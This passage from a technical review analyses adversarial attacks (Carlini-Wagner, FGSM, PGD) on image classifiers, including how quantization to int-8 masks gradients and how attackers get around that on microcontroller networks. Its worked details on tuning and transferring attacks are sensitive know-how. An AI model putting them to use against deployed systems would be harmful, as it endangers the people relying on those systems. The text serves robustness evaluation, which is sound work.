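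More iterations would fix this in a linear model, but perhaps not in a real network. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c makes the first steps greedy, reducing f as fast as possible regardless of distance, and the search can settle on a worse solution. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations.

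They therefore searched for c separately for each image, raising it when the attack failed and lowering it when the attack succeeded. Suppose that in the three-value model 0.01 has failed and 0.1 has succeeded. A binary search tries the midpoint, 0.055, which succeeds, then 0.0325, which fails, then 0.04375, which succeeds, and continues closing in on 0.04. Carlini and Wagner used 20 such steps. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best result for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

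An attacker who skips the search for c gets failed attacks if c is too small and larger changes than necessary if it is too large. Both errors make the network look more robust than it is. Stopping the attack too early can have the same effect.

*Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) ran each attack with the same settings on all five networks. Carlini-Wagner lowered the accuracy of VGG11, a convolutional network, on handwritten digits by only two percentage points, while DeepFool, another attack that looks for the smallest change, lowered it by 93. Zarras et al. attribute VGG11's resistance to Carlini-Wagner to its depth, and suggest that the attack does not rely heavily on gradients. An unfinished search is a more likely explanation, because Carlini-Wagner uses gradient descent and had no size limit to stop it from finding the changes that DeepFool found. Zarras et al. also list the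 untuned settings as a limitation.

On the MLPerf Tiny image networks, Costa and Pinto did search for c, starting from 0.01 and using ten search steps of ten iterations each, compared with the original attack's 20 steps of 10,000. The attack still reduced the floating-point networks' accuracy to 0.1% or less. However, the resulting distances may be longer than the minimum, because ten iterations leave little time to shrink a perturbation that has overshot.

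### Confidence: paying for certainty with size

With κ = 0, the attack's penalty reaches zero once two classes tie. Its results therefore lie close to the decision boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes. A small shift in the logits, from rounding or from differences between a surrogate and its target, can then undo the attack. A positive κ keeps the penalty active until the wrong class leads by κ.

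In the three-value model, κ = 0.21 multiplies the smallest perturbation by (0.42 + 0.21)/0.42, or 1.5, giving (−0.12, 0.06, −0.03). This larger perturbation can still succeed when the attacker's knowledge of the target is somewhat wrong. Suppose the attacker computed both perturbations on a surrogate, and the target has the same weights but a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.42. The κ = 0 perturbation lowers the target's margin only to 0.08 and fails, while the κ = 0.21 perturbation lowers it to −0.13 and succeeds.

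Carlini and Wagner measured this with two handwritten-digit networks, each trained on half of the data. They attacked one network and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The success rate rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, and levelled off near 100%. However, *Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* points out that a high κ can produce perturbations that people see.

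A κ that works well for one network may be useless for another, because κ is measured in logits. If every logit were ten times larger, κ = 20 would have the same effect as κ = 2 did before.

PGD has no κ, but its budget similarly affects how far past the boundary an example lands. In the three-value model, a budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.7, to −0.28, well past the boundary. PGD keeps raising the loss after the image is misclassified, while Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 starts shrinking the change. If PGD's examples transfer better to another network, it may be because they are further past the boundary.

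### The L0 and L∞ versions

The objective above measures the size of the change in L2. Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks for L0 and L∞, because gradient descent works poorly with those norms.

L0 counts changed values, so it has no useful gradient. The L0 attack therefore runs the L2 attack repeatedly and rules out one pixel after each run. To choose that pixel, it estimates how much each one contributed to lowering f by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient. It then fixes the pixel that contributed least at its clean value. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed by changing the remaining pixels, the L0 attack returns the last successful result.

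In the three-value model, the first run gives (−0.08, 0.04, −0.02). These changes lower the margin by 0.32, 0.08 and 0.02, so the attack rules out changing the third value. The second run gives (−0.084, 0.042, 0), and the attack rules out changing the second value. The third run gives (−0.105, 0, 0), and no more values can be removed. In a real network, this greedy process might miss a smaller set of pixels. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner counted a pixel once even if all three of its colour values changed, so their L0 figures can be as low as a third of the number of input values changed.

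The gradient of the L∞ norm is nonzero only for the largest change. If one value has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty reduces only the first. On the next step their roles may reverse, and the search oscillates without making progress. The L∞ attack avoids this by penalizing every change larger than a threshold τ, which starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with all changes below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the previous solution.

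For the three-value model, the smallest perturbation that works has an L∞ norm of 0.06. The attack would succeed with τ at 0.065 but fail at the next value, 0.058, so shrinking τ by a tenth at a time can leave the perturbation several per cent larger than necessary.

The L∞ version improved only slightly on the basic iterative method. With random target classes on CIFAR-10, its changes had an average L∞ norm of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the basic iterative method, and both attacks always succeeded. FGSM averaged 0.029 and succeeded only 51% of the time. Carlini and Wagner described their attacks as never worse than earlier ones, but with the easiest target class, the basic iterative method needed a slightly smaller change, about 0.008 against 0.009.

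### Three patterns on the same model

To reach the boundary, each attack must lower the margin from 0.42 to zero, but the attacks change the three input values differently. FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget move every value by the same amount ε. This lowers the margin by (4 + 2 + 1)ε, so ε must be 0.42/7 = 0.06. Carlini-Wagner L2 moves each value in proportion to its weight. A change of −t × (4, −2, 1) lowers the margin by (16 + 4 + 1)t, so t must be 0.42/21 = 0.02. The L0 attack moves only the value with the largest weight, by 0.42/4 = 0.105.

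| Attack | Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD (L∞) | (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06) | 3 | 0.104 | **0.060** |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | (−0.08, 0.04, −0.02) | 3 | **0.092** | 0.080 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | (−0.105, 0, 0) | **1** | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Each perturbation is the smallest in the norm that its attack minimizes or limits, but another perturbation is smaller in at least one other norm. Here, Carlini-Wagner makes smaller changes than PGD in L2 but larger ones in L∞.

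The perturbation pattern depends more on the norm than on the algorithm. Carlini-Wagner's L∞ version would optimize toward the same perturbation as FGSM, and PGD with an L2 budget of 0.092 would produce the Carlini-Wagner L2 perturbation. A study that compares L∞ PGD with Carlini-Wagner L2 changes both the norm and the stopping rule.

Costa and Pinto's measurements on real networks show the same trade-off. The table gives the average size of the changes made by attacks that cut floating-point accuracy to 0.1% or less. JSMA is an older attack that, like Carlini-Wagner L0, tries to change few pixels.

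| Task | Attack | Values changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 3,065 of 3,072 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 3,072 of 3,072 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Visual wake words | Carlini-Wagner L2 | 25,457 of 27,648 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Visual wake words | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 27,648 of 27,648 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Visual wake words | JSMA | 46 of 27,648 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

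The L2 attack changes nearly every value, but it changes most of them very little. On CIFAR-10, its average change per value is about a quarter of a brightness level on a 0–255 scale, compared with 1.1 levels for the L∞ attack. Rounding the image to whole levels could therefore erase much of the L2 perturbation, as discussed in the next section.

The last two rows have the same L2 norm but look very different. JSMA changes at most 46 of the picture's 9,216 pixels, some by as much as 80 brightness levels, while the L∞ attack changes every pixel by no more than about three levels. A person might notice a few bright specks sooner than a faint grain over the whole picture, and a detector that looks for isolated specks may miss the grain.

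In Carlini and Wagner's tests, people could see the L0 changes on handwritten digits but almost none of the L2 changes. On CIFAR-10, people could not tell the L2 or L∞ results from the original images. Carlini and Wagner declined to name a best norm because none matches human perception exactly. Carlini later added that many attackers don't need a small change and could use an entirely new input.

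### The defeat of defensive distillation

The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, which in 2016 was one of the most promising defences. In ordinary distillation, a small network learns from the output probabilities of a large one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and divides their logits by a temperature T, such as 100, during training. The finished network runs without the division.

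The second network learns to compensate by making its logits about T times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's test with T = 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. The probabilities were then so close to 0 and 1 that the computer often rounded the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but most of that apparent robustness was gradient masking.

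Carlini-Wagner uses the logits directly, so it still had a usable gradient. All three versions succeeded on every image tested from the handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 test sets. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the distance between the original digits and their adversarial versions, although the same change stopped JSMA almost completely.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average L2 distance with random targets from 0.33 to 0.60, while on digits it raised it only from 1.76 to 2.2. But the distilled CIFAR-10 network was still easy to fool, since 0.60 is about a third of the L2 norm of shifting every value by 8/255.

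They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by computing adversarial digits on an undefended network. These digits fooled the distilled network nearly every time at κ = 40, twice the κ needed between two ordinary networks. Dividing the logits by T restores a usable gradient, but FGSM still failed against distillation even then, for reasons that remained unexplained.

Defensive distillation has also failed on TinyML models. Costa and Pinto distilled the two MLPerf Tiny image networks and their own coffee-disease network. Carlini-Wagner L∞ reduced the accuracy of the floating-point versions of all three to 0%.

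### The cost compared with PGD

The original L2 attack runs up to 10,000 iterations for each of 20 values of c, or up to 200,000 gradient evaluations per image. A 20-step PGD run needs 20, and Mądry and colleagues' longest test used 2,000. Much of Carlini-Wagner's computation is optional, since Adam came within 5% of the best result in the first 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Costa and Pinto's version used about 100 iterations in total.

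Carlini and Wagner found their L2 and L∞ attacks about ten times slower than the basic iterative method, but none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image. The slower speed matters less to an attacker than to someone who wants to test thousands of images or generate attacks during training.

PGD's figure, however, is for a single perturbation budget, ε. To find the smallest change that works, an evaluator has to search over ε, as Carlini-Wagner searches over c. Ten search steps of 20 iterations each would take 200 gradient evaluations, still a thousandth as many as the original Carlini-Wagner attack.

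Cinà and colleagues added such a search to every fixed-budget attack in their comparison. Their limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image allows about 1,000 gradient steps, so they shortened Carlini-Wagner to fit.

On five CIFAR-10 models, four of them with defences, APGD and the newer minimum-norm attack DDN came closest to the smallest known L2 perturbations, both scoring 92.9%. Carlini-Wagner L2 was in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner was among the worst, scoring 62.5%, just behind FGSM with a search over ε at 62.9%, and it took about eight times as long as PGD. Even with no limit on perturbation size, it succeeded on only 86.2% of images, probably because it ran out of iterations. With its original settings it might score much higher, but with up to 200 times as much computation.

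Carlini has since said that PGD is better because it is simpler. DDN, or APGD with a search over perturbation sizes, would probably give tighter distance estimates than Carlini-Wagner on an MLPerf Tiny image network for the same computation.

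## What rounding to 8-bit integers does to each attack

Because an int-8 network has no useful gradient, attackers usually compute a perturbation on a floating-point version and apply it to the int-8 one. When Costa and Pinto did this on CIFAR-10, the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner left the int-8 network with 5.6% accuracy, while the L2 version left it with 75.7%. Rounding of faint pixel changes explains some of that gap, and some probably comes from how the two attacks were set up.

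### Why the gradient disappears

An int-8 layer rounds its output to the nearest integer step, so a graph of its output against its input looks like a staircase. Huckelberry and colleagues describe two problems for an attacker. The derivative is exactly zero on the flat part of each stair and undefined at the jump between stairs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a product of the derivatives of every operation in between, so a layer that rounds all its outputs makes the whole gradient zero almost everywhere. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged.

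The 8-bit network's predictions hardly differ from those of the floating-point version, so the adversarial examples probably still exist. Rounding is another form of gradient masking. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review of the security of language models on edge devices, warns that such masking gives a false sense of security.

Attackers have three ways around the problem. The simplest is to ignore the rounding: compute the perturbation on the floating-point network and transfer it.

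The attacker can also use the straight-through estimator, a method engineers use to train quantized networks. The attacker simulates the int8 network, rounding included, to compute its output, but treats the derivative of each rounding step as 1 when computing the gradient. The result approximates the average slope of the staircase that rounding creates, which is more useful to an attacker than the true gradient of zero.

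The last option is to query the network with slightly different inputs and compare its outputs. The slope estimate depends on how far apart the inputs are. Suppose the output rises in steps 0.1 wide and 0.1 high, so its average slope is 1. Inputs 0.001 above and below a point usually give a slope of zero, because both fall on the same step. If they fall on either side of a jump, the estimate is 0.1/0.002 = 50. Inputs 0.1 above and below the point give the correct slope of 1.

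### Can an attacker approximate the gradient on a microcontroller model?

Costa and Pinto argue that straight-through gradients do not work for TensorFlow Lite Micro, Google's software for running networks on microcontrollers, because the number of bits for the fractional part of a number varies from layer to layer, and even between the inputs, weights and outputs of one layer. They say the only feasible way to get a gradient is to convert everything back to floating point, and they regard an attack computed that way as a transfer attack.

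Costa and Pinto are right that an exact gradient is useless, but their argument against approximation is less convincing. The varying formats mean that each group of integers has its own scale and zero point. These are constants stored in the model, and Costa and Pinto's white-box attacker knows them. A simulation can therefore round each group correctly, and a straight-through estimator can treat every rounding step as the identity when computing the gradient.

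Other researchers have computed gradients for models in the ordinary TensorFlow Lite format, which TensorFlow Lite Micro also uses. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, extracted 244 such models from Android apps. Existing tools could convert only 16 of them to PyTorch, a framework that computes gradients, while the team's own tool converted 92.6%. Attacks on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks that used surrogate models, and needed perturbations a hundredth of the size. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) also reports successful FGSM, PGD and basic iterative attacks on converted models.

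This dispute is partly about terminology. Zhou and colleagues' tool removes the quantization operators that prevent PyTorch from computing gradients, and the resulting model is close to the floating-point copy that Costa and Pinto would call a surrogate.

A simulation that keeps the rounding is a better test of their claim. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) used simulated int-8 arithmetic to train and attack small networks that recognize imagined movements from brain signals, then checked the results on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. The simulated and real networks agreed on 95% to 98% of predictions for both clean and attacked inputs. This suggests that a simulation can be accurate enough to attack, but the result may not hold for TensorFlow Lite Micro, because the Jetson is far more powerful than a microcontroller and ran some operations in floating point.

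### What happens to the three patterns

Return to the model with three input values, whose margin is

margin = 0.42 + 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃

Suppose that the chip stores every input as a multiple of 0.1 and that the clean values are already such multiples. Each perturbation then changes as follows:

| Attack | Before rounding | After rounding | Margin after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM or PGD (L∞), ε = 0.06 | (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06) | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.28 |
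| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | (−0.08, 0.04, −0.02) | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0, κ = 0 | (−0.105, 0, 0) | (−0.1, 0, 0) | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0.21 | (−0.12, 0.06, −0.03) | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | −0.18 |

Before rounding, the first three perturbations brought the margin to exactly zero. Rounding enlarges all three of FGSM's changes, so the attack now pushes the margin well past zero and succeeds. Rounding erases two of the L2 attack's changes and enlarges the third, but not quite enough for the attack to succeed. The L0 attack fails because rounding shrinks its only change by a twentieth.

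FGSM succeeds here only because its budget is more than half a rounding step. With ε = 0.04, all of its changes would round to zero. An L∞ attack should therefore have no effect until its budget exceeds half a step, at which point it should have the effect of a whole step. Increasing the budget further should make no difference until it exceeds one and a half steps.

The L2 attack is easy to repair, either by raising κ, as the last row shows, or by attacking a simulation of the rounded network with straight-through gradients. The simulation gives a margin of 0.02 for the original perturbation, so the attack continues in the same direction. When the second change reaches 0.05, it rounds up to 0.1 and the margin drops to −0.18. For images, the original Carlini-Wagner attack used a cruder method that rounded every pixel to a whole brightness level and, if that undid the attack, adjusted one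 pixel at a time until the attack worked again.

The table also depends on where the clean values lie. A photograph's pixels are whole brightness levels, so they can sit in the middle of a rounding step, where small changes have no effect. Computed features, such as those of the keyword network, can lie anywhere within a step. A change of 0.02 would then push a value into the next step about one time in five, changing the stored value by 0.1 each time, so the average change would still be 0.02. Over hundreds of inputs, a faint perturbation would keep most of its effect, with some added noise.

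### Costa and Pinto's experiment

Costa and Pinto trained three networks in 32-bit floating point and then quantized each to int-16 and int-8. Clean accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.3% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 91.0% on visual wake words, and staying at 97.0% on the coffee-disease images.

They ran ten attacks, which did not include FGSM. Six need gradients: PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA, AutoAttack and EAD, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that also limits the sum of the absolute changes. The other four query the network. ZOO estimates gradients from the class probabilities, and Square Attack uses the probabilities to judge random changes. Boundary Attack and GeoDA use only the predicted class.

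For each attack, they looked for settings that would push the floating-point network's accuracy below random guessing (10% on CIFAR-10, 50% on visual wake words and 25% on coffee plants), then used the same settings for the quantized networks. They ran the gradient attacks only on the floating-point network and transferred the resulting adversarial images to the quantized networks. They ran the query attacks both directly and by transfer.

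This design favours the quantized networks, since an attacker targeting an int-8 device would tune the attack for it. Some query attacks also failed even in floating point. ZOO left the coffee network at 92.0% accuracy, and neither Boundary Attack nor GeoDA fooled the visual wake words network at all.

The table gives accuracy under transfer for every gradient attack except PGD, in the order float / int-16 / int-8.

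| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Visual wake words | Coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 6.6 / 46.1 / 78.4% | 7.5 / 49.9 / 69.9% | 2.3 / 8.0 / 40.6% |
| JSMA | 0 / 22.4 / 34.0% | 0 / 39.0 / 49.4% | 0 / 26.0 / 28.4% |
| EAD | 0 / 36.7 / 68.7% | 0 / 35.8 / 52.9% | 0 / 9.1 / 27.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0 / 34.2 / 75.7% | 0.1 / 32.3 / 50.5% | 0 / 7.4 / 46.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0 / 0.3 / 5.6% | 0 / 1.7 / 3.3% | 0 / 0.8 / 3.3% |
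| AutoAttack (L∞) | 7.1 / 8.0 / 9.8% | 1.3 / 1.8 / 2.2% | 6.0 / 6.0 / 9.5% |

The two L∞ attacks work almost as well on int-8 as on floating point, with int-8 accuracy at most 5.6 percentage points higher than floating-point accuracy. Under the other attacks, int-8 accuracy is 27 to 76 points higher.

For PGD, Costa and Pinto plotted accuracy against perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 and coffee plants, the floating-point and int-16 curves fell smoothly and overlapped throughout, while the int-8 curve fell in jumps, as expected from the staircase. PGD transferred much better on visual wake words than on the other two tasks.

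The budgets listed for PGD, from 0.0002 to 0.0008, may be ten times too small. If inputs run from 0 to 1, the largest is about a fifth of a brightness level, so rounding to int-8 should erase every change to pixels that start at whole levels. A range of 0.002 to 0.008, or about half a level to two levels, would fit the jumps. It would also fit the AutoAttack result, in which a budget of 0.004 reduced the floating-point CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 7.1%.

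### Does input rounding explain the results?

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation sizes fit the rounding explanation well. The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner has an average L2 norm of 0.08, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.08/√3072, or about 0.0014. If inputs run from 0 to 1, this is 0.37 of a brightness level. The same calculation gives 1.2 levels for the L∞ version and 0.78 for AutoAttack, both more than half a level. The int-8 network's accuracy was 75.7% under the L2 version and below 10% under the other two attacks.

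On visual wake words, the L2 attack was even fainter, with a root mean square change of 0.28 of a level. Int-8 accuracy still fell from 91.0% to 50.5%, although rounding should have erased most of the change. Some of the drop may come from a few larger changes that barely raise the root mean square. The largest change to any value averaged about 0.02, or five levels, compared with 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

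The int-16 results are a stronger objection to explaining the recovered accuracy by input rounding. A change of 0.37 brightness levels spans dozens of int-16 steps, so rounding the input cannot erase it. Yet the int-16 CIFAR-10 network kept 34.2% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with zero for the floating-point network. Rounding the input also could not remove JSMA's few large changes on visual wake words, but accuracy rose from zero to 39.0% on int-16 and 49.4% on int-8.

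A more likely cause in these cases is that the attacks stop too close to the decision boundary. DeepFool, JSMA, EAD and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner all minimize the change to the image, so quantization can undo them by shifting the boundary slightly. Under DeepFool, int-16 accuracy was 46.1% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on visual wake words. If tiny shifts in the boundary were equally likely in either direction, about half the images would return to the correct class.

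AutoAttack mostly relies on attacks that keep raising the loss after the network makes a mistake, so its examples are less sensitive to small shifts.

The success of the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner on int-8 is harder to explain, because it is also supposed to find the smallest change, though it probably didn't here. On CIFAR-10, its average change per value was 0.0044, slightly more than the maximum change AutoAttack was allowed. Costa and Pinto list ten iterations for it and no search for c, so the attack may have stopped well past the boundary. Its success could be due as much to this overshoot as to the L∞ norm.

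The 75.7% for the L2 version is therefore a poor measure of what Carlini-Wagner can do to an int-8 network. Costa and Pinto do not list a value for κ, so it was probably zero. A higher κ should make the attack more robust to both input rounding and shifts in the decision boundary.

### Is int-8 more robust, or does it hide the examples?

Costa and Pinto conclude that int-8 networks are generally more robust because quantization increases the average distance between an image and the decision boundary. But they also find evidence of gradient masking, which weakens that conclusion.

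The clearest evidence comes from ZOO and Square Attack, which were run on the int-8 networks both directly and by transfer from the floating-point versions. The direct attacks did worse in all nine comparisons, although they should have done better because they were tailored to the target. Each pair below gives int-8 accuracy under the direct attack, then under transfer.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Visual wake words | Coffee plants |
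|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5 / 39.6% | 84.0 / 64.0% | 97.0 / 92.0% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 67.8 / 56.3% | 64.6 / 51.7% | 65.2 / 38.9% |
| Square Attack, L∞ | 82.3 / 29.9% | 86.0 / 67.7% | 78.7 / 59.9% |

The int-8 networks had many adversarial examples that the direct attacks failed to find. On CIFAR-10, the direct ZOO attack produced no perturbation. Square Attack has a similar problem even though it doesn't use gradients, because it discards small improvements that leave the rounded probabilities unchanged.

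Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 by comparing outputs for slightly different inputs. On average, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero in floating point, 72.7% in int-16 and 88.2% in int-8. The rise at int-8 is consistent with gradient masking. Integer rounding doesn't explain the 70.2% in floating point, which could come from very confident predictions or a small test step.

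The evidence for a more distant decision boundary in the int-8 network comes partly from the black-box attacks. Boundary Attack starts from a large perturbation that already fools the network and gradually shrinks it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the floating-point and int-8 networks to similar accuracy, 7.7% and 6.5%, but the average L2 norm of its changes was 0.19 for floating point and 1.38 for int-8. On coffee plants, the norm was 7.15 for floating point and 25.56 for int-8.

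These figures measure how close Boundary Attack got to the original image. The decision boundary was much closer, as AutoAttack's transferred examples show. On CIFAR-10, they had an average L2 norm of only 0.17 and still left the int-8 network at 9.8% accuracy. For most images, int-8 adversarial examples therefore exist at roughly an eighth of the distance Boundary Attack reached. On coffee plants, the fraction is about a ninth. Rounding probably made it harder for Boundary Attack to shrink its perturbations.

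Costa and Pinto also argue that DeepFool's examples, which have the same L2 norm for all three networks, fool the quantized ones less often. This is weak evidence because, as explained above, examples that sit on one network's boundary can fail on another even if the second boundary is no further away on average. The int-8 networks may be slightly more robust, since AutoAttack left them 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the floating-point versions, a much smaller advantage than they had under most of the other attacks.

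### Do the gradients point in different directions?

Costa and Pinto also attribute poor transfer to quantization changing the gradient's direction. They converted the quantized networks back to floating point and measured the cosine similarity between these networks' gradients and those of the original networks. A similarity of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.99 on coffee plants but 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and visual wake words, for both int-8 and int-16.

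In support of this explanation, DeepFool, EAD and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner transferred to int-16 much better on coffee plants than on the other two tasks. But if the CIFAR-10 gradients were really perpendicular, a small step along one network's gradient would barely change the other network's loss, and PGD should have transferred badly. Instead, its floating-point and int-16 curves overlapped. A measurement problem seems more likely. For example, some software reports a similarity of zero when one gradient is entirely zero.

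Rehman and Shafique found that rounding barely changed the gradient's direction. Using simulated int-8 networks and correctly classified inputs, they measured average gradient similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 for their two architectures. The signs of the gradient entries, which are the only part of the gradient FGSM uses, agreed 98.6% and 97.8% of the time.

### Earlier and later evidence

Much of this debate goes back to *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* by Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019). They trained one- to four-bit networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, rounding only the weights in some networks and both weights and activations in others. They left the input and last layers in full precision, so input rounding could not affect their results.

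ZOO reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero on the floating-point network and on the networks with only their weights rounded. When the activations were rounded too, accuracy under ZOO was between 56% and 83%. Carlini-Wagner L2 with straight-through gradients cut the accuracy of these networks to between 5% and 11%, so rounding the activations had kept ZOO from finding adversarial examples that still existed.

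One-bit activations also weakened the simpler gradient attacks. The one-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 66% accuracy under both FGSM and the basic iterative method, while the floating-point network fell to 12% and 7%. With two to four bits, both attacks worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as they did in floating point, so the one-bit results are a poor guide to int-8.

Bernhard and colleagues also found that attacks transferred poorly between networks of different precisions, whose gradients were nearly perpendicular. But they had trained each network separately, so the weights differed for reasons other than rounding. Costa and Pinto made their networks by rounding a single trained network, as Rehman and Shafique did for some of theirs, so those networks' gradients should be much more alike. Bernhard and colleagues tried κ values from 5 to 25, which improved Carlini-Wagner transfer except when a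 one-bit network was involved, but made the changes to the inputs larger.

Later papers still disagree about whether quantization helps. In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues took Costa and Pinto's results to mean that quantized networks are about as robust as full-precision ones, which is more cautious than Costa and Pinto's own reading. Costa and Pinto attribute the conflicting results to researchers using quantization schemes meant for different hardware. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes them to whether researchers trained for robustness, and at which stage of quantization.

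*Securing LLMs in the Wild* states that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized networks than against the originals. Costa and Pinto's gradient attacks never succeeded more against the quantized versions. Huckelberry and colleagues' 2026 surrogate attack, covered in the next section, had about equal success against int-8 and floating-point models.

Rehman and Shafique's comparison is the most direct because they attacked the simulated int-8 network. They gave PGD a perturbation budget of 0.005, 20 steps and five restarts. On one of their two architectures, PGD reduced accuracy to 22.83% on the floating-point network and 22.57% on the int-8 network. Examples computed on the floating-point network and transferred to the int-8 network reduced its accuracy to 22.78%. Rounding probably didn't mask the gradients here, because masking would have made the direct attack clearly less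 effective than the transferred one.

The inputs were standardized brain signals. If the simulation rounded them over a range of −3 to +3 standard deviations, one step would be about 0.024 standard deviations, nearly five times the perturbation budget. The perturbation still worked, as expected when clean values can lie anywhere within a step, because a small change can push some of them across a rounding boundary. An int-8 keyword network may therefore offer less protection against faint perturbations than an int-8 image network.

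## Which attack does more damage to MLPerf Tiny models

PGD does more damage than FGSM to the MLPerf Tiny CIFAR-10 network when both have the same limit on perturbation size. On the visual wake words network, neither attack is clearly stronger in the one published comparison. Costa and Pinto ran PGD and Carlini-Wagner on these networks but limited the perturbation size only for PGD, so their results do not show which of the two does more damage.

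### Three meanings of "stronger"

An attack may be called stronger than another because it lowers accuracy more within a fixed budget, needs a smaller change to reach the same success rate, or takes less computation or fewer queries. An attack that is stronger by one of these measures is often weaker by another. When Cinà and colleagues tested L∞ attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, FGSM used about 60 forward and backward passes per image, including a search for the smallest budget that worked. The basic iterative method used nearly 2,000, but it scored 94.6% to FGSM's 62.9% on how close its changes came to the smallest known.

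Accuracy at a fixed budget and the change needed for a fixed success rate are both points on the curve of accuracy against budget. Two attacks can match at one point and differ elsewhere. Suppose attack A fools five images with changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, while attack B needs 0.02, 0.025, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20. Both leave 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, and both have a median change of 0.03. Yet B's average change is 0.075, almost twice A's 0.04. Cinà and colleagues therefore score attacks by the area under the whole curve.

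Mixing the measures in one table causes worse problems. Suppose a table lists 50% accuracy for FGSM and 38% for PGD, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255, and 0% for Carlini-Wagner with an average L2 norm of 0.08. Carlini-Wagner seems much stronger, but only because its perturbations had no size limit.

Counting only the Carlini-Wagner examples that fit within 8/255 would help but would be unfair to the L2 version, which doesn't minimize the largest change to any input value. In the earlier model with three input values, the L2 attack changes one value by 0.08, while an L∞ attack can succeed without changing any value by more than 0.06. With an L∞ budget of 0.07, the L2 attack would count as a failure even though an adversarial example exists within that budget.

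Two attacks run with different settings can still be ranked if one does more damage with a smaller change to the input. Both changes must be measured in the same norm on the same network, and both attackers must know the same amount about the target.

### FGSM and PGD on the int-8 networks

In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD on both MLPerf Tiny image networks, using 1,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They computed the perturbations on surrogate models. The table shows the target models' accuracy on clean images and on adversarial images transferred from the surrogates.

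| Target | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, int-8 | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, float | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Visual wake words, int-8 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Visual wake words, float | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

On the int-8 CIFAR-10 network, PGD fooled 120 more of the 1,000 images than FGSM, a gap of 12 percentage points. With that many images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is almost the same on the float network.

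On the int-8 visual wake words network, FGSM cost 12.7 points and PGD only 10.4. This can happen if PGD fits the surrogate too closely. PGD follows every bend in the surrogate's loss surface, including bends that the target doesn't have. For example, suppose that a surrogate with two input values has the margin

0.25 − 4δ₁ − 2δ₂ + 100δ₁δ₂

and that the target's margin is the same without the last term. With ε = 0.05, FGSM follows the slope at the clean input and raises both values by 0.05. PGD begins in the same direction, but once δ₁ passes 0.02, the last term makes it better to lower δ₂.

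| Attack | Perturbation | Surrogate's margin | Target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| PGD | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.10 | 0.15 |

PGD fools the surrogate but not the target, and FGSM does the opposite.

The gap may also be noise. It is 23 images, and PGD led by 11 on the float version of the same network. If overfitting to the surrogate consistently hurt PGD on this task, PGD should have lost both times. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the small differences between int-8 and float to "attack nondeterminism". But FGSM itself is not random, so any random variation in its results probably comes from training a separate surrogate for each target. Training several surrogates per target would show how large that variation is.

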